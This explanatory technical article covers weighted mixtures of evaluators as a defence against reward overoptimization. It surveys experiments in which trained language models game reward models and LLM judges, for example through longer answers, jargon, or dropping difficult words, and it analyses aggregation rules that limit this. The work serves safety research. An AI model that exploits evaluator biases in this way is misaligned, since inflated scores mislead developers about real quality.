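# Weighted mixtures of evaluators as a hedge against overfitting to one measure of quality

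## Evaluators, the quality they stand for, and overfitting to one measure

A weighted mixture of evaluators scores an AI system's outputs by multiplying each of several imperfect scores by a weight and combining the results. Developers use the combined score to train the system or choose among its outputs. In many versions, the weights also change as evidence arrives. The method is meant to address a well-known failure in which a system optimized hard enough for a single imperfect score tends to learn that score's mistakes.

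An *evaluator* is anything that gives an output a number. The number stands for the *target quality*, such as whether medical advice is right or whether a program does what its user needed. Developers usually can't observe target quality during training, because finding it out takes an expert's time or a long wait, so they use evaluators instead. Developers of language models use several kinds. A reward model is a neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one task, which a judge checks one by one. Older automatic metrics count things like the words a translation shares with a reference translation. A test suite runs a program and counts the tests it passes.

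Researchers have mostly studied these tools separately. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job under different names, and finds that fewer than 10% of citations cross from one field to the other. The differences between the tools hardly matter here, because they all turn an output into a score that can be wrong.

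### How choosing by score also chooses error

Write the score of an output y as

s(y) = q(y) + e(y),

where q is the target quality and e is the error. This is bookkeeping: e is whatever separates the two, positive for some outputs and negative for others. It starts to matter when somebody picks outputs by s, because a high score can come from high quality or from a large positive error, and the score alone does not distinguish them.

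Developers mostly use two procedures to select for high scores. *Best-of-n* draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement learning* changes the model itself, making outputs that scored well more likely next time. The model being trained or sampled is called the *policy*. Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy's output distribution from moving away from where it started. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) uses a form in which the policy maximizes the evaluator's score minus β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where y is an output, π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

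If the errors are pure noise, the damage is limited. Suppose quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, with the error averaging zero. Then the expected quality of an output that scores s is

average quality + (s − average score) × Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)).

When quality and the evaluator's noise have equal variance, an output that scores four points above average is on average only two points better than average. The score overstates the gain, but average quality still rises with it. Noise does more harm when its variance differs between outputs. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, simulated a choice among three options in which the worst option also had the least certain score. In 39% of a thousand draws, a policy that relied on the scores alone did worse than choosing at random.

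Most of the trouble comes from systematic errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits an LLM judge's error into a bias term and noise, and defines reward hacking as optimization pressure building up on the bias. The standard example is a bias toward longer answers. Suppose five answers to one question have known qualities out of ten, and an evaluator scores each one correctly except that it adds a point for every hundred words after the first hundred.

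| Answer | Words | Quality | Error | Score | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 40% |
| B | 200 | 8 | +1 | 9 | 15% |
| C | 300 | 5 | +2 | 7 | 30% |
| D | 600 | 3 | +5 | 8 | 14% |
| E | 900 | 2 | +8 | 10 | 1% |

B is the best answer and E, the worst, wins. But E is rare, and someone who draws only a few answers will seldom see it. The last column makes it possible to work out what best-of-n delivers on average:

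| n | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 4.2 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Picking by this flawed evaluator helps up to a point, because with sixteen draws the pool usually contains B and usually lacks E. With five hundred draws, it almost always contains E. The score keeps improving with more draws, so a developer watching only the score would have no reason to stop. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which the score keeps rising while target quality stalls or falls.

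How quality changes during optimization depends on which outputs the evaluator misjudges. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) computes a similar five-output case exactly and gets the same rise and fall in quality when the evaluator overrates rare outputs. When it overrates an output that the model already produces half the time, quality drops from the start. An error that is equal for every output does no harm, however large it is, because the ranking stays the same. The average size of an evaluator's error is therefore a poor guide to how safely one can optimize against it, because the errors that matter are those on the outputs that optimization will find.

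### Goodhart's law and the gold-model experiments

The general principle is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Its modern form dates to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, who worded it slightly differently. Many of the key ideas appeared earlier, in work by the psychologist Donald Campbell in 1969 and by the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, in 1975. Ordinary statistical overfitting is also an example of the law, in which the measure is the score on a finite sample and the goal is performance on new cases.

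For language models, evidence for the law was anecdotal until Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a cheap way to measure it. Plotting true quality against optimization would have required people to judge outputs at every stage of every run, which was too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They used those labels to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as the imperfect evaluators, or proxies. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the policy's outputs.

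The gold score rose and then fell, under best-of-n and under reinforcement learning alike. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves fit two short formulas:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how much early optimization gains and β how quickly the losses grow. Under best-of-n the peak lies at d = α/(2β), beyond which more searching lowers the gold score. Gao and colleagues fitted that formula on values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies with more training data did better. In this setup, the widely used KL penalty stopped the run earlier along the same curve but did not raise the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to settings.

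They attribute most of the fall to a general form of the length problem. Longer answers were better within the range the proxy learned from, but not far outside it, and optimization moves the policy outside that range. The experiment also counts the gold model's errors as correct, so under any settings it measures how far the proxy is from the gold model but not how far the gold model is from what people want.

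That experiment dates from 2022 and used models that are small by later standards. Its design has since become the standard test, and newer versions produce much the same curve. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rrubrics with a cheap LLM judge. Every twenty steps, a stronger judge from another company graded the same answers on a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a parallel run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a fixed bias would shift its whole curve up or down and could not make it fall while the training judge's curve rises.

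Sometimes the quality an evaluator stands for barely rises, if at all. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning against LLM judges, the judge accepted more answers in all 11 settings with logged acceptance rates, but accuracy on held-out questions rose by no more than 0.04 in any of 12 settings. The policies may be part of the reason, since training the smaller of them on correct rewards produced no clear gain either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a real case of the long-answer example. A legal model trained on a proxy reward went from right to wrong on 141 of 320 held-out questions and from wrong to right on 4, while its answers grew by 86 words on average and picked up citations and legal jargon.

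Training a single evaluator on more data helps, but the gains come slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number M of comparisons used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy, and their measurements fit this closely. Under that law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about 41%. A plain logarithm fits the data nearly as well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness. This slow growth is a good part of the case for putting the effort into several evaluators.

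### The mixture

With N evaluators giving scores r₁ to r_N, the simplest mixture is the weighted average

R = w₁·r₁ + … + w_N·r_N,

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The scores need a common scale first. A reward model's output has no natural zero and a rubric's runs from 0 to 1, and until somebody puts them in the same units a weight of one half means very little.

A second evaluator, added to the earlier example of five answers, ignores length and gives A to E the scores 7, 7, 5, 4 and 2. Three of these scores are off by a point. At equal weights, B wins with 8, A follows with 6.5, and E drops to 6. E would win only if the evaluator that favors length had more than five sixths of the weight. Neither evaluator is reliable, but the mixture does better than the first alone because the two err on different answers. If the second had also ranked E first, B could not have won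 at any choice of weights.

A mixture is *soft* when influence comes in degrees. An evaluator that has lately done badly may drop from a weight of 0.4 to 0.3 and still contribute. A hard rule lets one evaluator determine the score, for instance by switching to whichever looks best or by taking the lowest score on each output. *Continuously reweighted* means that the weights change during the run as evidence about the evaluators or the policy comes in, so at training step t the policy receives R_t, built from weights w_i(t). Changing the weights on bad evidence can make the mixture easier to exploit.

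Weighted mixtures are often used without being called that. A rubric score is one example. Yang and colleagues, like most who train on rubrics, compute it as the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met, though usually only one judge marks them all.

### Several estimates of one quality, or several qualities

The same weighted sum serves two purposes that call for different treatment, and the formula does not reveal which one is in play.

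In one case, all the evaluators estimate the same quality q, so r_i = q + e_i, where e_i is evaluator i's error. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, so the models differed only through randomness in training, and had them score a short answer about who created Superman. The scores varied widely. Since the answer has only one quality, at most one of ten different scores can be exactly right, and the spread is a direct sign of error. The weights in this case express how much each evaluator is trusted. Which weights are best is a factual question, and evidence such as a batch of human labels can help answer it.

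In the other, each evaluator has its own target: r_i = q_i + e_i, and the developers want all the q's. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train a single model that takes the weights as part of its prompt. In one of their examples, the weights are 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness, and the request is for bomb-making instructions. A full set of instructions would score high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness, and both scores would be correct. The weights here express what somebody wants, so no amount of labeling will show that 80/20 is more accurate than 60/40.

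*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists oversight with several objectives and uncertainty about the learned reward as separate remedies. The distinction matters when evaluators give different scores. A rule that cuts the weight of any evaluator whose scores differ from the rest makes sense for ten copies of one reward model, but applied to nine helpfulness scores and one harmlessness score, it would remove harmlessness. And a developer who treats every disagreement as a legitimate trade-off will keep giving weight to a broken evaluator.

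Disagreement between evaluators often reflects both a trade-off between their aims and error in the evaluators themselves. Suppose an answer to a medical question scores high for helpfulness and low for accuracy. The two evaluators have different aims, but a wrong medical answer is not very helpful, so part of the gap may exist because the helpfulness evaluator failed to detect the mistake. To separate the two sources, we can imagine replacing each evaluator with a perfect one for its own aim. Any disagreement that would remain is a trade-off, and the rest is error.

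Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) come close to running that test in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on medical rubrics and had three frontier models compare its answers with those of the untrained model. The judges favored the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but favored the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher in completeness, 0.85 lower in factual correctness and 2.91 lower in conciseness.

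Some of this was judge error. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced a weak training judge with a strong one, the loss in overall quality on medical questions shrank from 2.26 points to 0.95. They tentatively trace the remaining loss to the rubrics, which a better judge can apply more faithfully but cannot correct. In these rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewards an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% rewards it for being correct or leaving things out. An answer that makes more claims is more complete but has more chances to be wrong, and the weights heavily favor completeness.

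For mixed cases like this one the sum can have two levels:

R = Σ_k v_k · (Σ_j w_kj · r_kj)

The inner sum combines several estimates of aim k, and its weights w can be adjusted based on evidence. The outer weights v represent how much each aim matters, and people have to choose them. An algorithm that updates all the weights together from one signal cannot distinguish a change in what the developers want from a fault in an evaluator.

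## Why an average of evaluators is harder to exploit

When J evaluators all estimate the same quality q, the mixture comes to

R = q + w₁·e₁ + … + w_J·e_J.

If each evaluator's score is the answer's true quality plus an error, a weighted average whose weights sum to one preserves the quality and multiplies each error by its evaluator's weight. With five equally weighted evaluators, an answer that one of them overrates by ten points gains only two points in the average. A search for high scores therefore gains less from any one evaluator's errors.

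The argument assumes that the evaluators err on different outputs and that their scores share a scale. If all five overrate an answer by ten points, the average is also ten points too high. If their scales differ, the weights mean little. Even if both assumptions hold, an enormous error by one evaluator still causes a large error in the average, because averaging only divides it by five.

### Whether evaluators err on different outputs

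Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points.

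The reward models disagreed more when outputs were optimized against one of them. When one model was used to select the best of n answers, the others gave that answer a lower score than it did, and the gap was widest for models from a different pretraining run. Two models with different pretraining ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for assistant dialogue. Reinforcement learning also lowered the correlation between the models' rankings, most of all when the KL penalty was weak. So two evaluators with similar accuracy on a benchmark can still make different mistakes on optimized outputs.

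The evaluators' errors are still far from independent. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate outputs that the others selected. Errors are also correlated within panels of LLM judges. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and the ten in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provided about as much as 3.5.

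### How much error an average keeps

Suppose each evaluator's error averages zero and has variance σ², and the average correlation between pairs of errors is ρ. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances in it. Here that means J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by J and its variance by J²:

Var(average error) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + ((J − 1)/J)·ρ).

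The variance of the average error is σ²/J when the errors are independent and σ² when they are identical, in which case averaging does not reduce it. When the correlation ρ is between 0 and 1, adding evaluators lowers the variance toward ρσ² but never below it. If each error consists of a part shared by all the evaluators and a part specific to one, averaging shrinks only the specific parts.

The *effective number of evaluators* is the number of independent evaluators whose average would be equally reliable. Setting σ² divided by that number equal to the variance above gives

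effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Leslie Kish used the same algebra in survey sampling in the 1960s to discount respondents who resemble one another. At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, four evaluators count as 1.6 independent evaluators and a hundred count as 1.98, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is two.

### What a search can find

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) connects variance, which describes ordinary outputs, to the unusual outputs that a search selects. Afrin and Shihab consider a developer who draws K answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest average score. They bound the *overstatement*, which is that answer's score minus its true quality.

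Their main assumption is that the averaged error is *sub-Gaussian*, which means that for every number λ, the expected value of e^(λ·error) is at most e^(λ²v/2). Roughly, large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance v. If the errors follow a bell curve, v is the variance of the average error computed above.

The proof is short. The exponential of the largest of K errors can't exceed the sum of all K exponentials. Taking expectations and then logarithms shows that the expected largest error is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2, for any positive λ. The choice λ = √(2 log K / v) makes this as small as possible, and the result is

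expected overstatement ≤ b + √(2v log K),

with natural logarithms. The constant b is the average amount by which the evaluators misjudge every answer to the prompt alike. It inflates the winner's score but has no effect on which answer wins.

The table gives the results for K = 32, σ = 1 and b = 0. The last two columns also assume that everything follows a bell curve and that true quality has variance 1 and is independent of the errors. A perfect evaluator would then pick an answer of quality 2.07 on average.

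| Evaluators | ρ | Variance v | Effective number | Bound on overstatement | Expected overstatement | Expected quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 2.08 | 1.01 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 1.98 | 1.87 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.32 | 0.46 | 1.85 |

Four independent evaluators do better than a hundred correlated ones. The overstatement also falls much faster than the quality of the pick rises, so a developer who sees it shrink by two thirds shouldn't expect a similar improvement in quality.

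The bound is loose because high scores come partly from real quality. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of J, ρ and K with 50,000 prompts each, and the winner's overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. They also give a bound of 2√(2v log K) on the quality lost by not picking the best of the K answers. The loss can't be larger than the difference between the winner's error and the best answer's error, because otherwise the best answer would have won. In the simulations, the loss stayed below 12% of this second bound.

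The formula also shows how much more search additional evaluators allow for the same bound. The bound depends on v and K only through v·log K, so dividing v by the effective number of evaluators has the same effect as taking that root of K. With four independent evaluators, the bound takes 32⁴ draws, about a million, to reach the level it reaches after 32 draws with a single evaluator. With four evaluators at ρ = 0.5, it takes 32^1.6 draws, which is 256.

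A similar limit applies to training. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that if scores are sub-Gaussian under the starting policy, no policy can raise the expected score by more than √(2σ²·KL), where KL is the policy's divergence from the starting policy and σ² plays the role of v. The same argument applies to the averaged error, so v also limits how much reinforcement learning can gain from the evaluators' errors.

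For quality to rise and then fall, as it did in the example of the five answers, independent bell-curve errors are not enough: bad answers need a better chance of extreme scores than good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze questions with right and wrong answers. If right answers have the higher mean score but wrong answers have the larger spread, best-of-n improves at first and then picks wrong answers almost every time. For bell curves, the turn comes at roughly

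n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

Suppose the mean score is 1 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. Then n* is about 7. If all of that spread is evaluator error, averaging four independent evaluators halves both standard deviations and raises n* to about 3,000. If the evaluators' errors are correlated with ρ = 0.5, n* rises only to about 25. Averaging raises n*, but n* stays finite as long as the wrong answers keep the larger spread.

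### Rare, very large errors

All of this depends on the sub-Gaussian assumption. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, it is usually because one of them is extreme, not because both are moderately large. In a mixture, one evaluator's large error can therefore be enough to produce a high overall score.

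Averaging gives much less protection against large errors when they are more common than a bell curve predicts. If errors follow a bell curve with σ = 1, a single evaluator overrates an answer by more than 4 about once in 32,000 answers, and the average of four independent evaluators does so about once in 1.6 quadrillion. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ when t is large. One evaluator then overrates an answer by more than 10 once in a thousand answers. The average of four can be off by that much if just one of them is off by 40, which happens about once in 16,000 answers. A long search will find such an answer, even though averaging cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, just as it does with the bell curve.

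The largest error also grows faster with search when errors have heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tails with a number θ, which is 2 for bell-curve tails and below 1 for heavy ones, and shows that the expected maximum of K draws can grow like (log K)^(1/θ). Going from 32 draws to 1,000 roughly doubles log K, which multiplies the maximum by about 1.4 when θ is 2 and by about 4 when θ is one half.

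A KL penalty doesn't prevent exploitation when the score is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high expected score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. One way is to shift the starting policy so that it produces outputs scoring above a very high threshold t with probability c/t. This adds about c to the expected score, and the divergence goes to zero as t increases because such outputs were not very rare to begin with. If the extreme scores come from errors, quality stays at its starting level. An average of heavy-tailed errors is still heavy-tailed, so the same construction works against a mixture. By contrast, for light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, they prove that loosening the penalty raises quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit.

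Real reward models seem to be light-tailed, which is the safer case, as far as anyone has measured. Kwa and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave roughly bell-shaped scores to text written by a language model, though its scores for random strings were harder to classify. They also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would incur a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them by raising the size of each score to a power of up to ten, which preserves the ranking. When a policy was trained on the altered scores under a KL penalty, its score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

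These measurements are limited because scores on ordinary text can look harmless even when scores on the outputs that training later reaches do not. The good result for light tails also requires errors to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt.

Bounding the scores removes heavy tails. A rubric score between 0 and 1 with a weight of one fifth can change the mixture by at most 0.2, however wrong it is. Mroueh notes that most reward models have no such limit because their last layer outputs an unrestricted number.

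### Putting the scores on one scale

Reward models lack a natural zero because of how they learn from comparisons. The usual training method, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer answer y₂ to answer y₁ at

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₂) − r(y₁))).

The predictions depend only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding any constant C(x) to all scores for prompt x leaves every prediction unchanged, so the training data can't determine the constant, and two equally good reward models may use different ones.

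With a plain weighted average, the constants don't affect which answer a developer picks, because they shift the scores of all answers to a prompt equally. They do matter for any rule that compares one evaluator's score with another's, such as taking the minimum. If one model's scores for a prompt lie between 5 and 7 and another's between −3 and −1, the minimum is always the second model's score, and the first model has no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant during training with a small penalty on (r(y₁) + r(y₂))², which pulls the two scores in each pair toward opposite sides of zero.

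Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead subtract the score r_ref of a reference answer to the same prompt. For harmlessness they used a canned refusal. For helpfulness they estimated the 85th percentile of the scores of 64 sampled answers. They then apply a curve that flattens at the top:

u = −log(1 + e^−(r − r_ref)).

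An answer level with the reference gets −0.69 and no answer gets more than 0, so an evaluator that wildly overrates an answer already as good as the reference can add at most 0.69. This handles both the constant and the upper tail. However, the curve also flattens real differences between very good answers, and the result depends on the choice of reference. The argument for adding up the transformed scores also assumes that the judgments are independent given the answer, which is more plausible for helpfulness and harmlessness than for five estimates of the same thing.

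A plain average is also vulnerable to differences in the spread of evaluators' scores, a problem statisticians know from league tables. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the three are uncorrelated, and publications have variance 7 while the others have variance 1, the squared correlation with the overall index is 0.778 for publications and 0.016 for each of the others. By this measure, publications count 49 times as much as either of the others, despite the equal weights.

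The same thing happens in training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, samples several answers to a prompt, adds up each answer's rewards, and rescales the totals using their mean and standard deviation. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the resulting training signal is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, with one automatic metric for accuracy and one for readability. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and eventually it stopped writing Japanese. An LLM judge not used in training preferred the trained model's output to the untrained model's only 35.6%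 of the time.

The standard fix is to rescale each reward separately to mean zero and standard deviation one within the group of answers before adding them. With that change, the judge preferred the trained model's output 68.8% of the time. *GDPO* (2026) uses the same fix and reports that it also distinguishes combinations of rewards that the plain sum would merge.

Rescaling has limits of its own:

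- **Correlated evaluators still dominate.** In a second version of the dean's example, all three indicators have variance 1, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. Each of them then counts almost three times as much as publications. Two near-copies of one evaluator would crowd out a third in the same way.
- **Small differences can become large ones.** If a judge gives every answer in a group between 0.80 and 0.81, dividing by the standard deviation turns those trivial gaps into full-sized ones. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that under GRPO's rescaling, the minimum noise in the training update grows in inverse proportion to the variance of the reward.
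- **Long tails distort the scale.** Paruolo and colleagues warn that standardizing works less well for skewed or long-tailed scores. A few extreme values inflate the standard deviation and squeeze all the ordinary scores together.
- **Equal spread doesn't mean equal error.** The variance of a score contains real differences in quality as well as mistakes, so a careful evaluator and a noisy one can end up with the same standard deviation.

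Correcting for unequal error among evaluators requires outside evidence. Afrin and Shihab recommend fitting a curve from each evaluator's raw scores to a common measure of quality, using labeled outputs reserved for this purpose. They say converting scores to ranks is no substitute, because the difference between first and second place may not mean the same thing for two judges. But a curve fitted on ordinary outputs may be wrong for the outputs that optimization later finds.

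### Weights from the error covariance

If some evaluators are more accurate than others, an equally weighted average can do worse than the best evaluator alone. For example, if two evaluators have independent errors with variances of 1 and 4, their plain average has an error variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is higher than the better evaluator's variance of 1. Giving the better evaluator a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2 reduces the variance to 0.8.

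The general rule uses the covariance matrix Σ, which lists each error's variance and its covariance with every other error. A mixture with weights w has error variance wᵀΣw. Among weights that sum to one, the variance is smallest when

w is proportional to Σ⁻¹**1**,

where **1** is a column of ones. For independent errors, this weights each evaluator by one over its error variance. Correlation moves weight away from evaluators that duplicate each other. With three equally accurate evaluators, two of them correlated at 0.8 and the third independent of both, the weights come to 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47.

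The formula can also produce negative weights. If the evaluators with variances 1 and 4 have errors correlated at 0.6, the weaker one gets a weight of about −0.08. Subtracting a little of its score cancels part of the shared error, but it also rewards outputs for scoring badly with that evaluator. Adding the constraint that weights be non-negative when minimizing wᵀΣw avoids this, and in this example it drops the weaker evaluator.

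A developer has to know Σ to use these results, but Σ describes errors relative to a quality that nobody observes. The evaluators' scores alone can't determine Σ, because an error that all the evaluators share can't be distinguished from quality in their scores. Developers therefore need an *anchor*, a source of evidence about quality from outside the mixture, such as human labels or executable tests.

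Anchors are noisy too. Afrin and Shihab show that if the anchor's error is independent of the evaluators' errors and has variance τ², it adds τ² to every entry of the estimated matrix, as though all the evaluators shared an extra error. In their simulation of four evaluators with ρ = 0.5, an anchor with τ² = 1 raised the estimated variance of the average from 0.62 to 1.63. With that estimate, the search bound for 32 draws is about 3.36 instead of the true 2.08.

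This kind of noise adds the same τ² to every mixture whose weights sum to one, so it does not change which weights are best. It does distort the estimate of how much search the mixture can withstand. An anchor that shares mistakes with one of the evaluators is worse, because that evaluator then looks more accurate than it is and gets too much weight.

Two anchors with independent errors would solve the noise problem. The covariance between the errors measured against each anchor contains no τ², and in the simulation it came within 0.002 of the true value. But independent anchors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as anchors and found that the rank correlation between the models' scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

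Sample size is another obstacle. On the mathematics problems, where exact answers served as one of the anchors, Afrin and Shihab tried to certify an upper limit on the error variance from 80 pairs of answers. Their estimates had a median of 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, too large for the limit to be useful. They calculate that a useful limit would require around 100,000 pairs. Correlations between evaluators also change as training changes the policy, so a matrix estimated at the start may describe outputs that the model no longer produces. These difficulties may help explain why no weighting rule picked clearly better answers than the plain mean in their comparison on real data.

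## Mean, minimum and the soft rules between them

Weighting evaluators by their past errors takes more labeled data than most developers have. Another approach needs only the scores for the answer being judged. If four evaluators give an answer mediocre scores and a fifth gives it a very high one, a developer can discount the fifth score without knowing how accurate that evaluator has been. Several aggregation rules do this, and they differ in the kinds of evaluator faults they tolerate.

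### What one faulty evaluator can do

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The median is the middle score in sorted order, and the minimum is the lowest score. A fourth rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean. This penalty is usually λ times the variance of the scores, where the developer chooses λ.

Suppose five evaluators score an answer whose true quality is 5. Four of them score it correctly, and the fifth scores it ten points too high or too low.

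| Rule | Fifth evaluator gives 15 | Fifth evaluator gives −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 3 |
| Median | 5 | 5 |
| Minimum | 5 | −5 |
| Mean minus ½ × variance | −1 | −5 |

The mean does not protect against an evaluator that overrates answers, because a policy that can keep inflating that evaluator's score can keep raising the mean. An evaluator that underrates answers by the same amount shifts the mean just as far, but it does less harm under optimization because a search for high scores skips the answers it underrates.

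The minimum has the opposite weakness, because one evaluator that underrates a good answer is enough to give it a low combined score. If one evaluator underrates every answer by the same large amount, the minimum always equals that evaluator's score, and the developer is again relying on one evaluator. The minimum can't exceed an answer's true quality, though, as long as at least one evaluator doesn't overrate that answer.

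The disagreement penalty applies whether a lone dissenter scores an answer above or below the other evaluators. In the table, an answer that four evaluators correctly rate at 5 ends up at −1 because the fifth rates it too highly. Raising evaluator i's score by a small amount changes the combined score by (1 − 2λ(r_i − mean))/N times that amount. This is negative once r_i exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ), so a policy can gain by getting a lower score from its most favorable evaluator. If all the evaluators overrate an answer equally, the variance is zero and there is no penalty.

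The median withstands both faults as long as fewer than half of the evaluators fail on the same answer. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) tested this on panels of three LLM judges by planting errors in their scores. The judges rated several attributes at once, so the paper used the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' sets of scores. For a single attribute, this is the ordinary median. One test replaced 30% of the judges' ratings with random extremes on every attribute. On a scale from 0 to 4, the typical error was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean.

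The geometric median's advantage over the mean depends on the kind of error. When the planted errors were unbiased noise, the mean was slightly better, and without planted errors the geometric median was at most 6.4% less accurate. With unlimited errors in 40% of the ratings, the typical error was 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median. Both are useless on a scale that ends at 4. If each of three judges fails independently 40% of the time, at least two fail on 35% of answers, and a median of three ratings can't withstand two failures. The experiment measured accuracy on fixed answers, so it doesn't show how well the geometric median would withstand a policy trained to exploit it.

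The minimum is also less accurate than the mean or median when no evaluator is faulty, because it uses less of the information in the scores. If five evaluators have independent, normally distributed errors with variance 1, the error variance is 0.20 for the mean, 0.29 for the median and 0.45 for the minimum. The effective number of evaluators is therefore 5, 3.5 and 2.2 respectively.

### Deriving the soft minimum

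The minimum puts all the weight on the evaluator with the lowest score. A softer version starts from default weights u, such as 1/N for each evaluator, and shifts weight toward low scores at a price. For each answer, it chooses the weights w that minimize

Σ w_i·r_i + τ·KL(w‖u), where KL(w‖u) = Σ w_i·log(w_i/u_i).

The first term is the weighted average of the scores. The second is a penalty for moving away from the default weights. The positive number τ, called the *temperature*, controls the size of this penalty.

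The solution needs no calculus. Let Z = Σ u_i·exp(−r_i/τ) and define the weights

w*_i = u_i·exp(−r_i/τ) / Z,

which are positive and sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r_i = −τ·log(w*_i/u_i) − τ·log Z. Substituting this for r_i turns the quantity to be minimized into

τ·KL(w‖w*) − τ·log Z.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of weights are the same. The best choice is therefore w = w*, and the value it achieves is

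soft minimum = −τ·log Σ u_i·exp(−r_i/τ).

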